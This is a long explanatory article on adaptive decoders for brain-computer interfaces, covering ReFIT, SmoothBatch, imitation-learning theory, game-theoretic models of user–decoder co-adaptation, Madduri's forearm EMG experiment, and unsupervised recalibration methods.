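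A paralysed person can't make the arm movements used in the first stage. Gilja and colleagues therefore restrained both of the monkeys' arms and had them watch a recording of a moving cursor, and performance was similar. *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis* (Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues, 2015) reports that they later adapted the system for two people with ALS. The approach also works with other decoders. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, a neural network trained in the ReFIT style transmitted 2.41 bits per second, compared with 2.12 for a carefully tuned ReFIT Kalman filter, though this comparison covered only one monkey over two days.

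ReFIT's label takes its direction from the target but its speed from the old decoder's output. In the earlier example of the slipped electrode, if we read the numbers as speeds, the user wants 10 cm per second, but the signal is 16 instead of 20, so the decoder (D = 0.5) produces 8 cm per second. The label is then 8 cm per second towards the target, which the old decoder already achieves, so refitting leaves D at 0.5. In this simple case, the rule can correct a wrong direction but can't correct movement that has become too slow.

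### SmoothBatch

ReFIT refits the decoder once and then leaves it alone for the session. SmoothBatch, which Orsborn, Dangi and colleagues introduced in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation on Intermediate Time-Scales Facilitates Rapid BMI Performance Improvements* (2012), keeps refitting during use but moves only part of the way each time:

D_new = αD_old + (1 − α)D*

Here D* is the decoder that best fits the latest batch of data, and α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old decoder kept in the update. A larger α therefore means slower learning. This is easy to get wrong, because a larger "learning rate" usually means faster learning, and some papers multiply D* by α instead. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami, 2025) multiplies D* by α but calls α = 0.75 slow, which fits the version above much better.

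Take the slipped electrode once more, this time with a position decoder and the correct icon as the label. With the old decoder (0.5) the cursor stops at 8 cm instead of 10, and the best fit to the new data is D* = 0.625. With α = 0.75, the update gives

D_new = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.531

and the cursor now stops at 8.5 cm. Each further update removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after four updates the cursor stops about 0.6 cm short, provided the user's signals don't change. If someone read α the other way round, the first update alone would take the cursor to 9.5 cm.

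Slower learning is useful because each D* is unreliable. Malcolm and colleagues' forearm interface has 64 electrodes and refits its decoder's 128 weights about every 20 seconds. Each EMG value averages a quarter of a second, so a batch contains only about 80 non-overlapping stretches of signal. If the errors in successive fits are independent, blending with α = 0.75 eventually reduces the standard deviation of the decoder's error to about 38% of what it would be if each fit replaced the last. However, the decoder also takes longer to adapt when the signals really have changed.

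Orsborn and colleagues tested SmoothBatch on one monkey, updating the decoder every one to two minutes. They started from four kinds of decoder, including one with arbitrary weights. At first the monkey reached almost no targets, but within about 13 minutes on average it was reaching more than eight a minute, whichever kind of decoder it had started with. It kept up this performance after the updates stopped. Some of the improvement presumably came from the monkey's own learning rather than from the decoder updates.

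Updates can be more frequent still. *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (2022) describes an exoskeleton controlled by a man paralysed in all four limbs. One process decoded his brain signals ten times a second, while another updated the decoder every 15 seconds from the latest 150 samples. But the user then has to learn to use a decoder that keeps changing. Carmena suggests adapting the decoder only until performance is good enough and then keeping it fixed.

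### Training as imitation

In imitation learning, a machine learns to act by copying an expert that supplies the right action for each situation. *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning* (Merel, Carlson and colleagues, 2015) showed that ReFIT and SmoothBatch both fit this description. The learner is the decoder, which acts on the user's neural signals and the cursor's current state. The expert is the rule that infers the user's intended movement. It can supply the right action because it is given the target's position, which the decoder lacks.

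A learner that only watches an expert rarely sees how to recover from a mistake, because the expert rarely makes one. Open-loop calibration has the same problem. If the training cursor glides straight to each target, the recording contains no moments when the cursor is too high and the user is trying to bring it down. If the decoder then pulls the cursor upwards in live use, such moments become common, but the decoder has never trained on the signals they produce. This helps explain why decoders calibrated in open loop do worse when they go live.

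The standard remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Merel and colleagues adapted to brain–computer interfaces. The user makes a movement with the current decoder, including any errors it causes. The software labels every moment with the intended movement, adds the result to all the earlier data, and refits the decoder before the next movement. If the first decoder is too poor to use, the software can mix its output with the correct movement for a while and then withdraw the help. As long as the labels are right, the learning loop is beneficial because each decoder trains on the kinds of situation that it and its predecessors bring about.

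The theory measures success by regret, the total extra error over K movements compared with the best single decoder chosen in hindsight. If the software refits on all the data each time, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of K, so the average extra error per movement shrinks towards zero. For a moving average such as SmoothBatch, the bound grows in proportion to K. The average error may then level off above that of the best single decoder, because old data lose influence and the noise in recent batches never fully averages out.

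These guarantees assume that the user's signals for a given intention don't change during training, and the specific rates also assume a linear decoder and squared error. If the signals drift, forgetting old data may help, and Merel and colleagues add that a moving average may also help when a distracted user produces some meaningless data. Most importantly, the theory measures error against the labels, so if the rule misjudges what the user wants, a decoder can have low regret and still reproduce the rule's mistakes.

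Merel and colleagues' experiments were simulations in which the same rule generated both the user's neural activity and the training labels, so the labels in the basic tests were guaranteed to be correct. Refitting on all the data did best and the moving average did worst. The method also learned to control a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles. For this task, the software calculated an efficient reach and used that as the label, because rotating a velocity towards the target doesn't define an intention for each joint.

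### Which old data to keep

In *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues (2025) compared ways of reusing old data in a much larger group, using EEG recordings from 61 people with 7 to 11 sessions each. In one task, people imagined opening and closing their left or right hand to move a cursor left or right. In the other, they imagined moving both hands to send it up and rested to send it down. The target was known in every trial, and each person did 150 trials of each task per session.

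For each person, the researchers first trained a neural network on the other 60 people's first sessions. Before each new session, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on that person's earlier data, using either the latest session or all earlier ones. They started either from the original network or from the most recently fine-tuned version. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Data for fine-tuning | Starting point | Left/right accuracy | Up/down accuracy |
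|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original network | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Latest session | Original network | 75.1% | 77.1% |
| Latest session | Last fine-tuned version | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| All earlier sessions | Original network | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| All earlier sessions | Last fine-tuned version | 78.8% | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning the previous version of the decoder on data from all earlier sessions worked best, as the theory of dataset aggregation would suggest, but the gain over no fine-tuning was under five percentage points. Using data from only four earlier sessions worked about as well, and very slightly better in the up/down task (80.0%), perhaps because the oldest recordings no longer matched how people produced their signals.

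All these decoders also corrected the incoming EEG for shifts in its overall statistics, a simpler adjustment that mattered more and requires no labels. Without it, the original network's accuracy fell to 57.9% and 59.9%. Much of the difference between sessions therefore seems to lie in the general properties of the signal, which a system can correct for without assuming anything about the user's intention.

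The study tested the new decoders on recordings of people steering a cursor with an older decoder, so the data contain only their reactions to the older decoder's mistakes. Wimpff and colleagues expect their results to hold in live use, and speculate that the gains would be larger because users could adapt too. That is plausible, but replaying recordings can't confirm it.

### When the user isn't heading straight for the target

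All these methods depend on the rule about intention, which can be wrong even when the target is known. Merel and colleagues simulated two kinds of error. When the user's real aim differed from the label by a fixed rotation, the decoder compensated for the rotation and the cursor worked as well as before. Random differences made performance worse, but only gradually. They conjectured that moderate errors that depend on the situation may do no more harm than random ones. People often depart from a straight path for reasons that depend on the situation, and simple calculations with noise-free signals suggest what a decoder would learn from these departures.

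Pauses to think can bias the decoder if the labelling rule assumes that, whenever the cursor is off the target, the user intends to move it towards the target at 4 cm per second. Suppose the recording contains 100 moments of holding still on targets, labelled zero, and 25 moments of holding still during pauses, all with the target on the right. The signals are the same in both cases, so the decoder can do no better than average the labels, and the cursor will drift right at 0.8 cm per second whenever the user tries to keep it still. If the pauses are spread evenly over targets in all directions, the errors cancel. ReFIT mostly avoids the problem when the cursor stops during a pause, because it sets the speed in each label to the cursor's speed.

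If users change their minds about which target to aim for, the retrained decoder can become too slow. Suppose targets appear equally often on the left and right, and a fifth of the time the user is heading for the side opposite the recorded target. Each wrongly labelled moment cancels a correctly labelled one, so only 60% of the relationship between signal and movement remains. D falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the cursor still moves in the right direction but at 60% of the intended speed. If the software applied ReFIT's rule repeatedly, the loss would compound, because each new set of labels would take its speeds from an already slower decoder.

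Steering around an obstacle is worse because the error is systematic. If a target is 10 cm to the right, behind a barrier, the user might first move diagonally to a point 5 cm across and 5 cm up, then diagonally down to the target. The labels point at the target, so they are correct only on the second half of the path. On the first half, the user is aiming up and to the right, but the labels point straight right at the start and then increasingly downward, until they are 90 degrees off at the top of the detour. A decoder trained only on such detours, half of them over the barrier and half under it, would produce about 27% of the correct vertical speed, and its horizontal speed would be about 15% too high. The user would then find it harder to get around the next barrier. Adding direct reaches to the training data would reduce the effect.

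Gilja and colleagues tested a monkey on a task with barriers, and it succeeded on 75% of trials using ReFIT and 77% using its arm. They had trained the decoder only on direct reaches and didn't refit it on the detours, so the result shows that a decoder trained under the straight-line assumption can still work when the user later takes indirect paths. That is a good reason to keep calibration tasks simple and to be careful about retraining on freer use. Where the labels remain unreliable, Merel and colleagues suggest combining them with a reward for reaching the goal.

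The last case is a user who compensates for a biased decoder. Suppose the decoder sends the cursor 20 degrees too high, and the user has learned to aim 20 degrees too low. The cursor goes straight to the target, as the user intends, so the label is correct. But refitting then pairs "aim 20 degrees low" with "go straight", and the new decoder keeps the whole bias. If the user had compensated for only 10 degrees, the refit would remove the other 10, and the user would still have to aim 10 degrees low. This is the fixed rotation that Merel and colleagues found harmless, and the cursor does work well as long as the user keeps aiming low. But when the user is tired or distracted and aims naturally, the cursor goes too high again.

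## What happens when user and decoder learn at the same time

In the last example, the user had finished adapting before the software refitted the decoder. Often both are still changing. With the slipped electrode described earlier, the cursor stops at 8 cm instead of 10. Either side can correct the whole error alone, the user by raising E from 1.6 to 2 or the software by raising D from 0.5 to 0.625. If both do so before the next movement, the cursor goes to 12.5 cm, and the error grows from 2 cm to 2.5 cm. If both then correct the overshoot in full, E returns to 1.6 and D to 0.5, the cursor stops at 8 cm again, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

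Smaller corrections avoid the problem. If each side had moved only halfway at the first step, E would have been 1.8 and D about 0.56, and the cursor would have stopped at 10.1 cm. Engineers use the term "two-learner problem" for situations like this, where the right adjustment for each side depends on the other's next move, which it can't observe.

### Co-adaptation as a game

Madduri, working with Samuel Burden and Amy Orsborn, analysed co-adaptation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The simplest version has one electrode and one direction of movement. The user chooses E, the decoder's software chooses D, and the cursor covers a fraction DE of the distance to the target. Each side tries to minimise a cost made up of the task error and its own effort:

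User's cost = τ²(1 − DE)² + λE²

Decoder's cost = τ²(1 − DE)² + λD²

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily effort counts. Effort represents muscle or neural activity for the user and is a penalty on large weights for the decoder. Engineers often add such a penalty to keep a model from fitting noise.

At an equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing its own number alone. To find one, take the slope of each cost with respect to that side's own number and set it to zero:

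λE = τ²D(1 − DE)

λD = τ²E(1 − DE)

Multiplying the first equation by E and the second by D makes the right-hand sides equal, so E² = D². The two numbers must also have the same sign, because with opposite signs the two sides of each equation would have opposite signs too. So E = D, and substituting this into either equation gives

E = D = ±√(1 − λ/τ²)

for any λ between 0 and τ². The negative solution is a user who pushes the opposite way and a decoder that reverses the signal, which works just as well.

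With λ = 0.25 and τ² = 1, E and D are both about 0.87, and the cursor covers 75% of the distance. Neither the user nor the decoder corrects the last quarter because doing so isn't worth the effort. The user's cost is 0.25. Tensing hard enough to reach the target would remove the task error but raise the cost to 0.33.

The equations also hold when E and D are both zero. Effort is wasted if the decoder ignores the user, and nonzero decoder weights are useless if the user does nothing. This state is unstable when λ is less than τ², because a small move by both sides in the same direction lowers both costs. When λ is τ² or more, the penalty on effort is too high and zero is the only equilibrium.

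### How fast each side can learn

An equilibrium matters only if the two learners can reach it. In the model, each side repeatedly takes a step down the slope of its own cost. The step sizes are the learning rates α_E and α_D. (Here a larger α means faster learning, the reverse of its meaning in SmoothBatch.)

Close to an equilibrium, the slopes are nearly straight lines, so simple equations describe what happens to a small deviation. Let e be how far E is from its equilibrium value, and d how far D is from its own. With τ² = 1, one update gives

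e_new = (1 − 2α_E)e − α_E(2 − 4λ)d

d_new = (1 − 2α_D)d − α_D(2 − 4λ)e

At λ = 0.5, the term 2 − 4λ is zero, so neither deviation affects the other. Each update multiplies e by 1 − 2α_E and d by 1 − 2α_D. These multipliers are the system's eigenvalues. A deviation shrinks to zero only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, so each learning rate must be between 0 and 1. A rate of 0.25 halves the deviation at each step, and a rate of 0.5 removes it in one step. A rate of 0.75 overshoots but still settles, while at 1.1 each overshoot is 20% larger than the last.

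That rule holds only when λ = 0.5. At other values the cross terms remain, and the limit on each side's learning rate depends on the other's rate. With λ = 0.25, a user who learns at a rate of 0.5 can work with any decoder rate below 0.8, but if the user learns at 0.9, the decoder has to stay below about 0.31. An engineer therefore can't choose a safe decoder rate without some idea of how fast the user learns.

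Müller and colleagues (2017), whose work Madduri summarises, had already modelled user and decoder as two linear systems that reduce a shared cost function. They tested the idea with people who used a computer mouse to track a target in one dimension. Performance was best when the decoder's learning rate stayed within a certain range.

### Wandering together without losing accuracy

As λ approaches zero, effort stops mattering and every pair with DE = 1 is perfect. The cursor lands on the target with E = 1 and D = 1, with E = 2 and D = 0.5, or with E = 0.5 and D = 2. The eigenvalues at E = D = 1 become 1 and 1 − 2(α_E + α_D). The first describes movement along the curve of perfect pairs, and because it is exactly 1, nothing brings the pair back after it shifts. The second describes errors in the product DE, which die away if the two rates add up to less than 1.

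A small effort penalty brings the pair back, but slowly. Suppose λ = 0.01 and both rates are 0.25. One update removes 99% of a small error in where the cursor stops. But if the user has begun to tense harder and the decoder has lowered its gain to match, one update removes only 1% of that shift, and halving it takes about 69 updates. At one update every 20 seconds, that is 23 minutes. Random disturbances could push the pair a long way in that time, and the task error in the log would hardly change. The user would notice, because doubling E means working twice as hard. Halving E would reduce the user's effort, but the decoder would then amplify noise twice as much.

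Adding electrodes gives the user and decoder more equally good solutions to drift between, and the effort penalty doesn't rule these out. With two electrodes over different muscles, the user could move the cursor with one muscle, the other or any mixture. In the model, each choice has a matching decoder that gives the same error and the same total effort. The penalty fixes only the overall size of E and D. Merel and colleagues found much the same in an optimisation with up to 200 simulated neural channels. Different random starting points led to different encoders and decoders, but all reached the same value of the objective.

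### What the game assumes

Real users may not fit the model. In the model, user and decoder learn in separate steps at constant rates, with no slower process such as overnight consolidation. Signals at different electrodes can change independently, although neighbouring muscles often work together in practice. The encoder and decoder are linear, the costs are smooth, and the formulas above assume that both sides weigh effort equally.

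The user must also be able to tell which small change would lower their own cost, and Madduri concedes that it is debatable whether a brain can do this. Calculating the exact slope of the cost would require each side to know the other's settings. Madduri therefore ran a hundred simulations in which each side tried small random changes and used only the effect on its own cost, and they still converged.

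The most important assumption for drift from the user's intent is that the user and the decoder are both reducing the same task error. If the decoder has inferred the wrong target, the equilibrium they reach no longer matches what the user wants.

### Fourteen people and a forearm

The University of Washington team tested the model with the forearm cursor described earlier and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Madduri's 2024 dissertation gives the details. According to Gillam, Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation funded the work, and Orsborn is a scientific adviser to Meta Reality Labs.

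Fourteen people without motor disorders, with an average age of 23, each wore 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm. They tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved along a smooth but unpredictable path. Each person completed two blocks of eight five-minute trials. Every trial began with random decoder weights, so at first the cursor was hard or impossible to control. The software was set to update the decoder every 20 seconds but actually updated it about every 18. The updates relied on the same assumption as ReFIT, that the user always wanted to go straight to the target.

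People found very different ways to control the cursor. Some used the wrist like a joystick, while others clenched their fists, pointed a finger or waved the whole hand. The decoder adapted to all of these, as one would expect if many encoders can work equally well.

The eight trials in each block covered every combination of two learning speeds, two effort penalties and two kinds of starting weights. To see what the users were doing, Madduri fitted a linear regression to each 20-second window. This encoder predicted the muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and from the cursor's errors in both.

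| Decoder setting | Values compared | Effect on tracking error | Estimated encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Each update keeps 75% (slow) or 25% (fast) of the old decoder | Slow reduced error more (p = 0.0001) | Changed less during fast trials (p < 0.001) |
| Effort penalty | 100 or 1,000 | No significant difference (p = 0.33) | Larger with the higher penalty (p < 0.05) |
| Starting weights | All positive or all negative | No significant difference (p = 0.67) | Same size, with slight differences in which decoders and encoders matched |

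All 14 people must have improved more with the slow decoder, because 0.0001 is the smallest p-value this test can produce with that many people. But slowing the decoder helps only up to a point. In pilot tests, keeping 50% of the old decoder worked about as well as keeping 75%, and only the fastest setting did harm.

Madduri sees this as support for the game's prediction about learning rates, and suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for users to match it. Noise could also explain the result, and Madduri mentions random fluctuations in the muscle signals as a possible cause. If the errors in successive fits are independent, the fast decoder ends up with about twice as much random error as the slow one, even with a user who learns nothing. The game gives little reason to expect trouble at the fast setting. In the slipped-electrode example, a decoder that goes 75% of the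 way at each update settles unless the user overcorrects by more than a quarter. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. A test with longer batches could help, because it would reduce the noise in each fit without changing how much of the old decoder each update keeps.

The effort penalty is a clearer case of a decoder changing its user. If the two sides have different penalties, λ_E and λ_D, the equilibrium satisfies

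E/D = √(λ_D/λ_E)

DE = 1 − √(λ_E λ_D)/τ²

Suppose both penalties start at 0.01, with τ² = 1, and an engineer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.1. D falls from about 1 to 0.55, and E rises from about 1 to 1.75. The user now works 75% harder, while the cursor covers 97% of the distance, down from 99%.

The same pattern appeared in the experiment, but it was weaker. A higher penalty made the decoder's weights smaller and the estimated encoder larger. Users made up for only part of the change, so the cursor moved more slowly on average. Some users worked harder to keep up the speed, some kept their effort steady and accepted a slower cursor, and others did a little of each. The lack of effect on tracking error is less informative, because Madduri chose the two penalties after pilot tests partly so that they wouldn't affect it.

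### Waggoner's objection

All the findings about encoders depend on the regression. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the regression can't generally show whether the user has changed.

Because of the feedback loop, the estimate of the encoder can shift when the decoder changes, even if the user responds to every situation exactly as before. The regression compares the user's muscle signals with the state of the task, which includes the cursor's errors. Those errors depend on the decoder, so changing the decoder also changes the data used to estimate the encoder.

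Suppose a user produces 2 units of muscle activity for each centimetre of error, up to a maximum of 10 units. Early in a trial the decoder is poor, the errors are around 10 cm, and the user produces 10 units, so the regression gives an encoder of 1. Later the decoder is better, the errors are around 4 cm, and the user produces 8 units, so the regression gives 2. The encoder seems to have doubled, although the user has followed the same rule throughout.

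A changing user can also look fixed, as Waggoner proves by comparing two users. The first always follows u = E*x, where x is the state of the task and E* never changes. The second follows u = (E* + Δ)x, where Δ varies over time but cancels out in the regression within each window. The regression estimates E* for both. For example, someone who responds to errors of the same size with a gain of 1 for ten seconds and 3 for the next ten looks just like someone with a steady gain of 2. The proof needs changes that cancel within a window, or task variables so closely related that the regression can't separate them, so it doesn't show that a lasting change in a linear user would go unnoticed. The first problem is also smaller for a linear user, since the regression should recover a truly linear encoder whatever the errors, provided the noise in the muscle signals is unrelated to them. But human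 responses have limits and delays, and in a closed loop the noise moves the cursor and so affects later errors.

The objection is serious for the finding that encoders changed less with the fast decoder. Errors fell further during slow trials, so the regression's input data also changed more. The user with the 10-unit limit would show a larger change in the slow condition without having learned anything. Nothing shows that this happened, but the regression alone doesn't rule it out.

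Madduri's experiment contains better evidence that users learned. Tracking error in the middle and at the end of trials was lower in the second block than in the first. Both blocks used the same eight combinations of settings, and the decoder restarted from random weights on every trial, so it could not have carried anything over from earlier trials. The improvement must have come from the users, unless the electrodes recorded better signals as the session went on. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the encoder, but it can't show how the users changed or which decoder setting helped them most.

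Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings affected the joint behaviour of user and decoder, and asks only that claims about "shaping" users be limited to that joint behaviour. Knowing about the joint behaviour may be enough for someone who just wants an accurate cursor, but it isn't enough for rehabilitation, which Burden mentions to Gillam as a use for the method. Rehabilitation aims to change the patient, so a therapist would need to know that the patient had learned to use a muscle differently, and that the decoder hadn't simply made the exercise easier.

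### Random probes

Waggoner's main remedy is to add small random changes to the decoder, replacing D with D + δ. The software chooses δ independently of anything the user has done. It might make the cursor slightly too sensitive to the right for a moment and slightly too sluggish a little later. The cursor then moves in ways the user didn't cause and couldn't have predicted.

Because the software records every δ, an analyst can isolate the part of the cursor's movement that came from the probes and see how the muscles responded to it. To check for learning, the analyst compares responses to similar probes early and late in a trial, when the errors are similar in size. The user with the 10-unit limit would respond the same way both times, while someone who had learned a new strategy would respond differently.

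The probes must be large enough to cause a response that stands out from the noise, but each one makes cursor control a little worse. If there are many, the user may learn to distrust the cursor and respond more cautiously, which would change the behavior being measured. A test would also need enough probes in each part of the trial to average out the noise, which is hard when the decoder changes every 18 seconds.

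Waggoner also suggests longer experiments that don't keep restarting the decoder, which might distinguish brief adjustments from lasting ones. Another option is a model in which the user has a hidden state that develops over time. That would help only if researchers could justify its assumptions about how people learn.

### Is joint learning better than learning by one side?

Performance often improves when the user and decoder both learn, but the decoder's changes may account for all of the improvement. Even if both changed, the result may be no better than either could have achieved alone. Merel and colleagues make this point and also explain the result mentioned earlier, that in theory joint learning can't beat the best fixed decoder.

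If joint learning ends with a particular encoder and decoder, someone who had known that decoder in advance could have installed it on the first day and kept it fixed, leaving the user only the encoder to learn. Joint learning can therefore be seen as one way to search for a good encoder-decoder pair, and its result can be no better than the best possible pair.

Merel and colleagues therefore do the search in software, using a model of the user's signals. The program improves the encoder for the current decoder, then the decoder for the new encoder, and repeats. It has to limit signal strength, because otherwise the best encoder would have neurons firing infinitely fast. It also penalises encoders that require the neurons to vary together in unfamiliar ways, which fits what Sadtler and colleagues found about the mappings monkeys can learn in a day. The user then receives the finished decoder,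 which stays fixed. Merel and colleagues tested this with people whose movements controlled simulated neurons. The participants learned encoders that suited the fixed decoders, and their performance improved as the theory predicted.

As Merel and colleagues acknowledge, the search may be too hard to compute, and it may use the wrong model of what users want or can learn. The same problems would make an adaptive decoder hard to tune. But an adaptive decoder, unlike one computed in advance, can respond to signal drift and to what the person actually does.

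Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, reaches a more favourable result for joint learning by comparing it with any given fixed decoder, which may not be the best one. He shows that joint learning does better, with a chosen level of confidence, if its total loss plus a safety margin is less than the smallest expected loss for a user learning with the fixed decoder. For 1,000 movements, each scored as a hit or a miss, the margin at 95% confidence is at least 86 misses, and it grows if success on one movement affects the next. The smallest expected loss is hard to know because it describes how well the person could have done with a decoder they weren't using. Rabadi admits that it is not generally available, though it may be possible to estimate it.

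So the two results don't conflict. An adaptive decoder can beat a mediocre fixed one and still lose to the best.

A decoder can also account for the user's learning as it adapts. In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) treated the user and decoder as two controllers and proposed an update rule that allows for the user continuing to change. In the slipped-electrode example, such a decoder would predict that the user will tense harder, so it would make a smaller correction, or none.

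Whether this helps the user depends on what the decoder minimises. In the game with λ = 0.25 and τ² = 1, suppose the decoder can predict the user's response to each value of D and picks the D that minimises its own cost. It chooses D = 0.74 instead of 0.87. The user responds by working harder, raising E to 0.93, but the cursor covers only 68% of the distance. The decoder's cost falls from 0.25 to about 0.24, while the user's rises to 0.31. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested three learning algorithms on people in games where the person and the machine had different goals, and found that the machine's algorithm could determine which equilibrium they reached.

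The best-known evidence from implants is a 2014 monkey study by Orsborn and colleagues, which Madduri summarises. The monkeys formed stable patterns of neural activity even though the decoder was adapting. The more stable the patterns, the better the monkeys performed, and they recovered their skill quickly each day. Their control was also more robust to changes in context. These results are more encouraging than those of Ganguly and Carmena's experiment, in which no stable pattern emerged when the decoder was retrained every day. The size of the decoder's changes seems to matter, since Orsborn and colleagues found that it affected how much the monkeys' neural activity changed. Orsborn's study shows that lasting learning is possible with an adapting decoder, but it doesn't show that joint learning is better.

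The best argument for joint learning may be that it makes a difficult decoder easier to learn. Madduri cites work by Oby and colleagues (2019) in which gradual changes to the decoder helped users control an interface that was hard to learn at first. Those users could in principle have become equally skilled by starting with the final decoder, but someone who can barely move the cursor gets little useful feedback and may give up before learning anything.

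## When a decoder trains on its own guesses

At home, the system isn't told which target the user intends to select. Someone writing an email chooses among dozens of keys, buttons and links, and the system records only their neural signals and the cursor movements its decoder produced from those signals. To keep retraining, it must either interrupt the user with a calibration task or infer the labels itself, which researchers call unsupervised recalibration. Calibration tasks limit the decoder's quality because they provide only as much data as the user is willing to supply. Inferred labels, or pseudo-labels, remove that limit, but the decoder then influences the labels in its training data as well as the signals.

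### Working back from the click

A click is the closest a user comes to stating where they meant to move the cursor. In *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015) had four people with paralysis type by steering a cursor around an on-screen keyboard. Whenever someone selected a key, the software labelled each moment of the preceding movement with the direction from the cursor to that key. It used only the last five seconds before the selection, and it dropped moments when the cursor was moving away from the key or was already very close to it. These rules exclude much of the time when the user was thinking or slowing down to click. They also keep the decoder's worst errors out of the training data, because they drop moments when the user was trying to approach the key but the decoder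 moved the cursor away from it.

Over 19 sessions, the participants typed 12.0 correct characters per minute with decoders trained on these labels and 11.4 with decoders trained on known targets. The two rates were close, but participants always used the self-labelled decoder second in a session, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

For longer sessions, Jarosiewicz and colleagues added two simpler corrections. The software updated its estimate of each electrode's average activity between blocks of typing, and it subtracted any steady pull on the cursor. With both corrections and self-labelled retraining on, two participants typed for one to two hours without slowing down. With all three off, both slowed, and one of them, T7, soon couldn't type at all. Restoring just the two simpler corrections let him type again, and his original decoder then did at least as well as a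 self-labelled one (10.0 characters per minute against 8.6). Over a couple of hours, most of the damage seems to have come from shifts in average activity, as in Wimpff and colleagues' EEG recordings, so retraining on pseudo-labels had little left to correct.

Another participant, T6, typed in six sessions over 42 days. Each later session started with the last decoder from the session before, and her typing speed held up without any calibration task after the first day. The series ended when the separate decoder that detected her clicks became unreliable. The software did not retrain the click decoder on its own guesses, but the cursor decoder's training labels depended on it.

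### Why 15 degrees is harmless and 30 is not

Suppose eight targets lie in a circle around the cursor, 45° apart, and the software labels each movement with the target closest to the cursor's initial direction. The user wants the target on the right, at 0°. Signal drift has rotated the decoder's output by 15°, so the cursor sets off at 15°. The closest target is still the one at 0°, so the label is correct and retraining removes the whole error.

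If the rotation is 30°, the cursor heads 30° away from the intended target but only 15° away from the neighbouring target at 45°, so the software labels the movement with the neighbour. The same happens for all eight targets, so retraining teaches the decoder to send every movement to the next target around the circle, and the error grows from 30° to 45°. After that, the cursor always heads straight for the target next to the intended one, so the log shows no error and further retraining changes nothing.

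The tipping point is 22.5°, halfway between two targets. Noise changes some individual labels but not the tipping point. If the direction of each movement scatters with a standard deviation of 10°, a decoder rotated by 15° gets about 23% of its labels wrong, and successive rounds of retraining reduce the rotation to about 10°, 5° and 2°. A decoder that starts at 30° gets about 77% of its labels wrong, and retraining increases its rotation to about 35°, 40° and 43°.

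How often the system retrains also matters. If drift adds 5° a day, a daily update has only 5° to correct, well short of the tipping point. After five days without retraining, the error is 25°, past the tipping point, so the next update makes it worse.

So far the user has not corrected the error, but in live use people see the cursor going the wrong way and steer it back. Suppose the target is 10 cm to the right, the decoder is off by 30°, and the user keeps aiming at the target from wherever the cursor is. The cursor sets off too high, but the user's re-aiming brings it down, so it follows a curve and arrives after about 11.5 cm. When it is 5 cm from the target, it is moving 65° away from the direction of the neighbouring target and only 30° away from the direction of the right one. The neighbouring target fitted the start of the movement better, but it no longer fits the rest. If the user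 then clicks, the software can identify the target from the click's position and label the whole path correctly, and retraining removes all 30° of error.

The corrections therefore provide evidence about the target that doesn't depend on the decoder being right, unlike the decoder's output. In this simple case, they work for any rotation below 90°. Beyond that, aiming at the target moves the cursor further from it, so the user would have to find another strategy.

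### Inferring the target from the whole path

Clicks can be rare when someone is reading or browsing. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues therefore infer the target from the cursor's movements and make clicks optional. They use a hidden Markov model, which estimates an unobserved quantity that changes over time (here, the target) from observations that depend on it.

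The software divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and treats each square as a possible target. Every 20 milliseconds, the model gives the target a 99.9% chance of staying where it was and splits the remaining 0.1% equally among the other squares. It then compares the cursor's direction with the direction to each square. Movement towards a square makes that square more probable. Direction counts for less when the cursor is close to the square, because a tiny movement there can change the angle a lot.

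A search algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of targets for the whole recording. Because it works backwards as well as forwards, a late turn can change the label for the start of a movement. The software also calculates how confident the model is at each moment and fits a new decoder that minimises

Σ w‖(g − p) − Du‖²

where g is the inferred target, p the cursor's position, u the neural signals, and w a weight that is larger when the model is more confident. The neural signals play no direct part in choosing g. If the old decoder consistently moves the cursor to one side and the user doesn't correct it, the model can be confidently wrong.

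### Matching today's signals to an earlier day's

Distribution alignment matches new signals to earlier ones without guessing the target. Sadtler and colleagues found in monkeys that signals from many electrodes mostly vary together in a few underlying patterns. These patterns can survive even when individual electrodes lose or gain neurons overnight. *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stabiliser that finds the patterns on a reference day and again on the new day. It then rotates the new set to match the old one, using the electrodes that have changed least as fixed points, and passes the rotated signals to the old decoder.

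In monkeys, the stabiliser restored good control after severe and abrupt disturbances to the recordings, and it could outperform retraining on known targets. It worked even when the neural activity contained little information about the cursor's direction, which would make any guess about the target poor. Other versions use neural networks to reshape the new signals until their distribution resembles that of the old signals. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* argues that label-free methods like these are ideal for implants because they should be simpler to use in the clinic.

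Alignment can go wrong when the signals for the eight evenly spaced targets form an even ring, because the ring looks the same after a turn of 45°. The shape of the distribution is then not enough to identify the correct rotation, so alignment depends on having enough stable electrodes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this symmetry explains some of the failures they saw.

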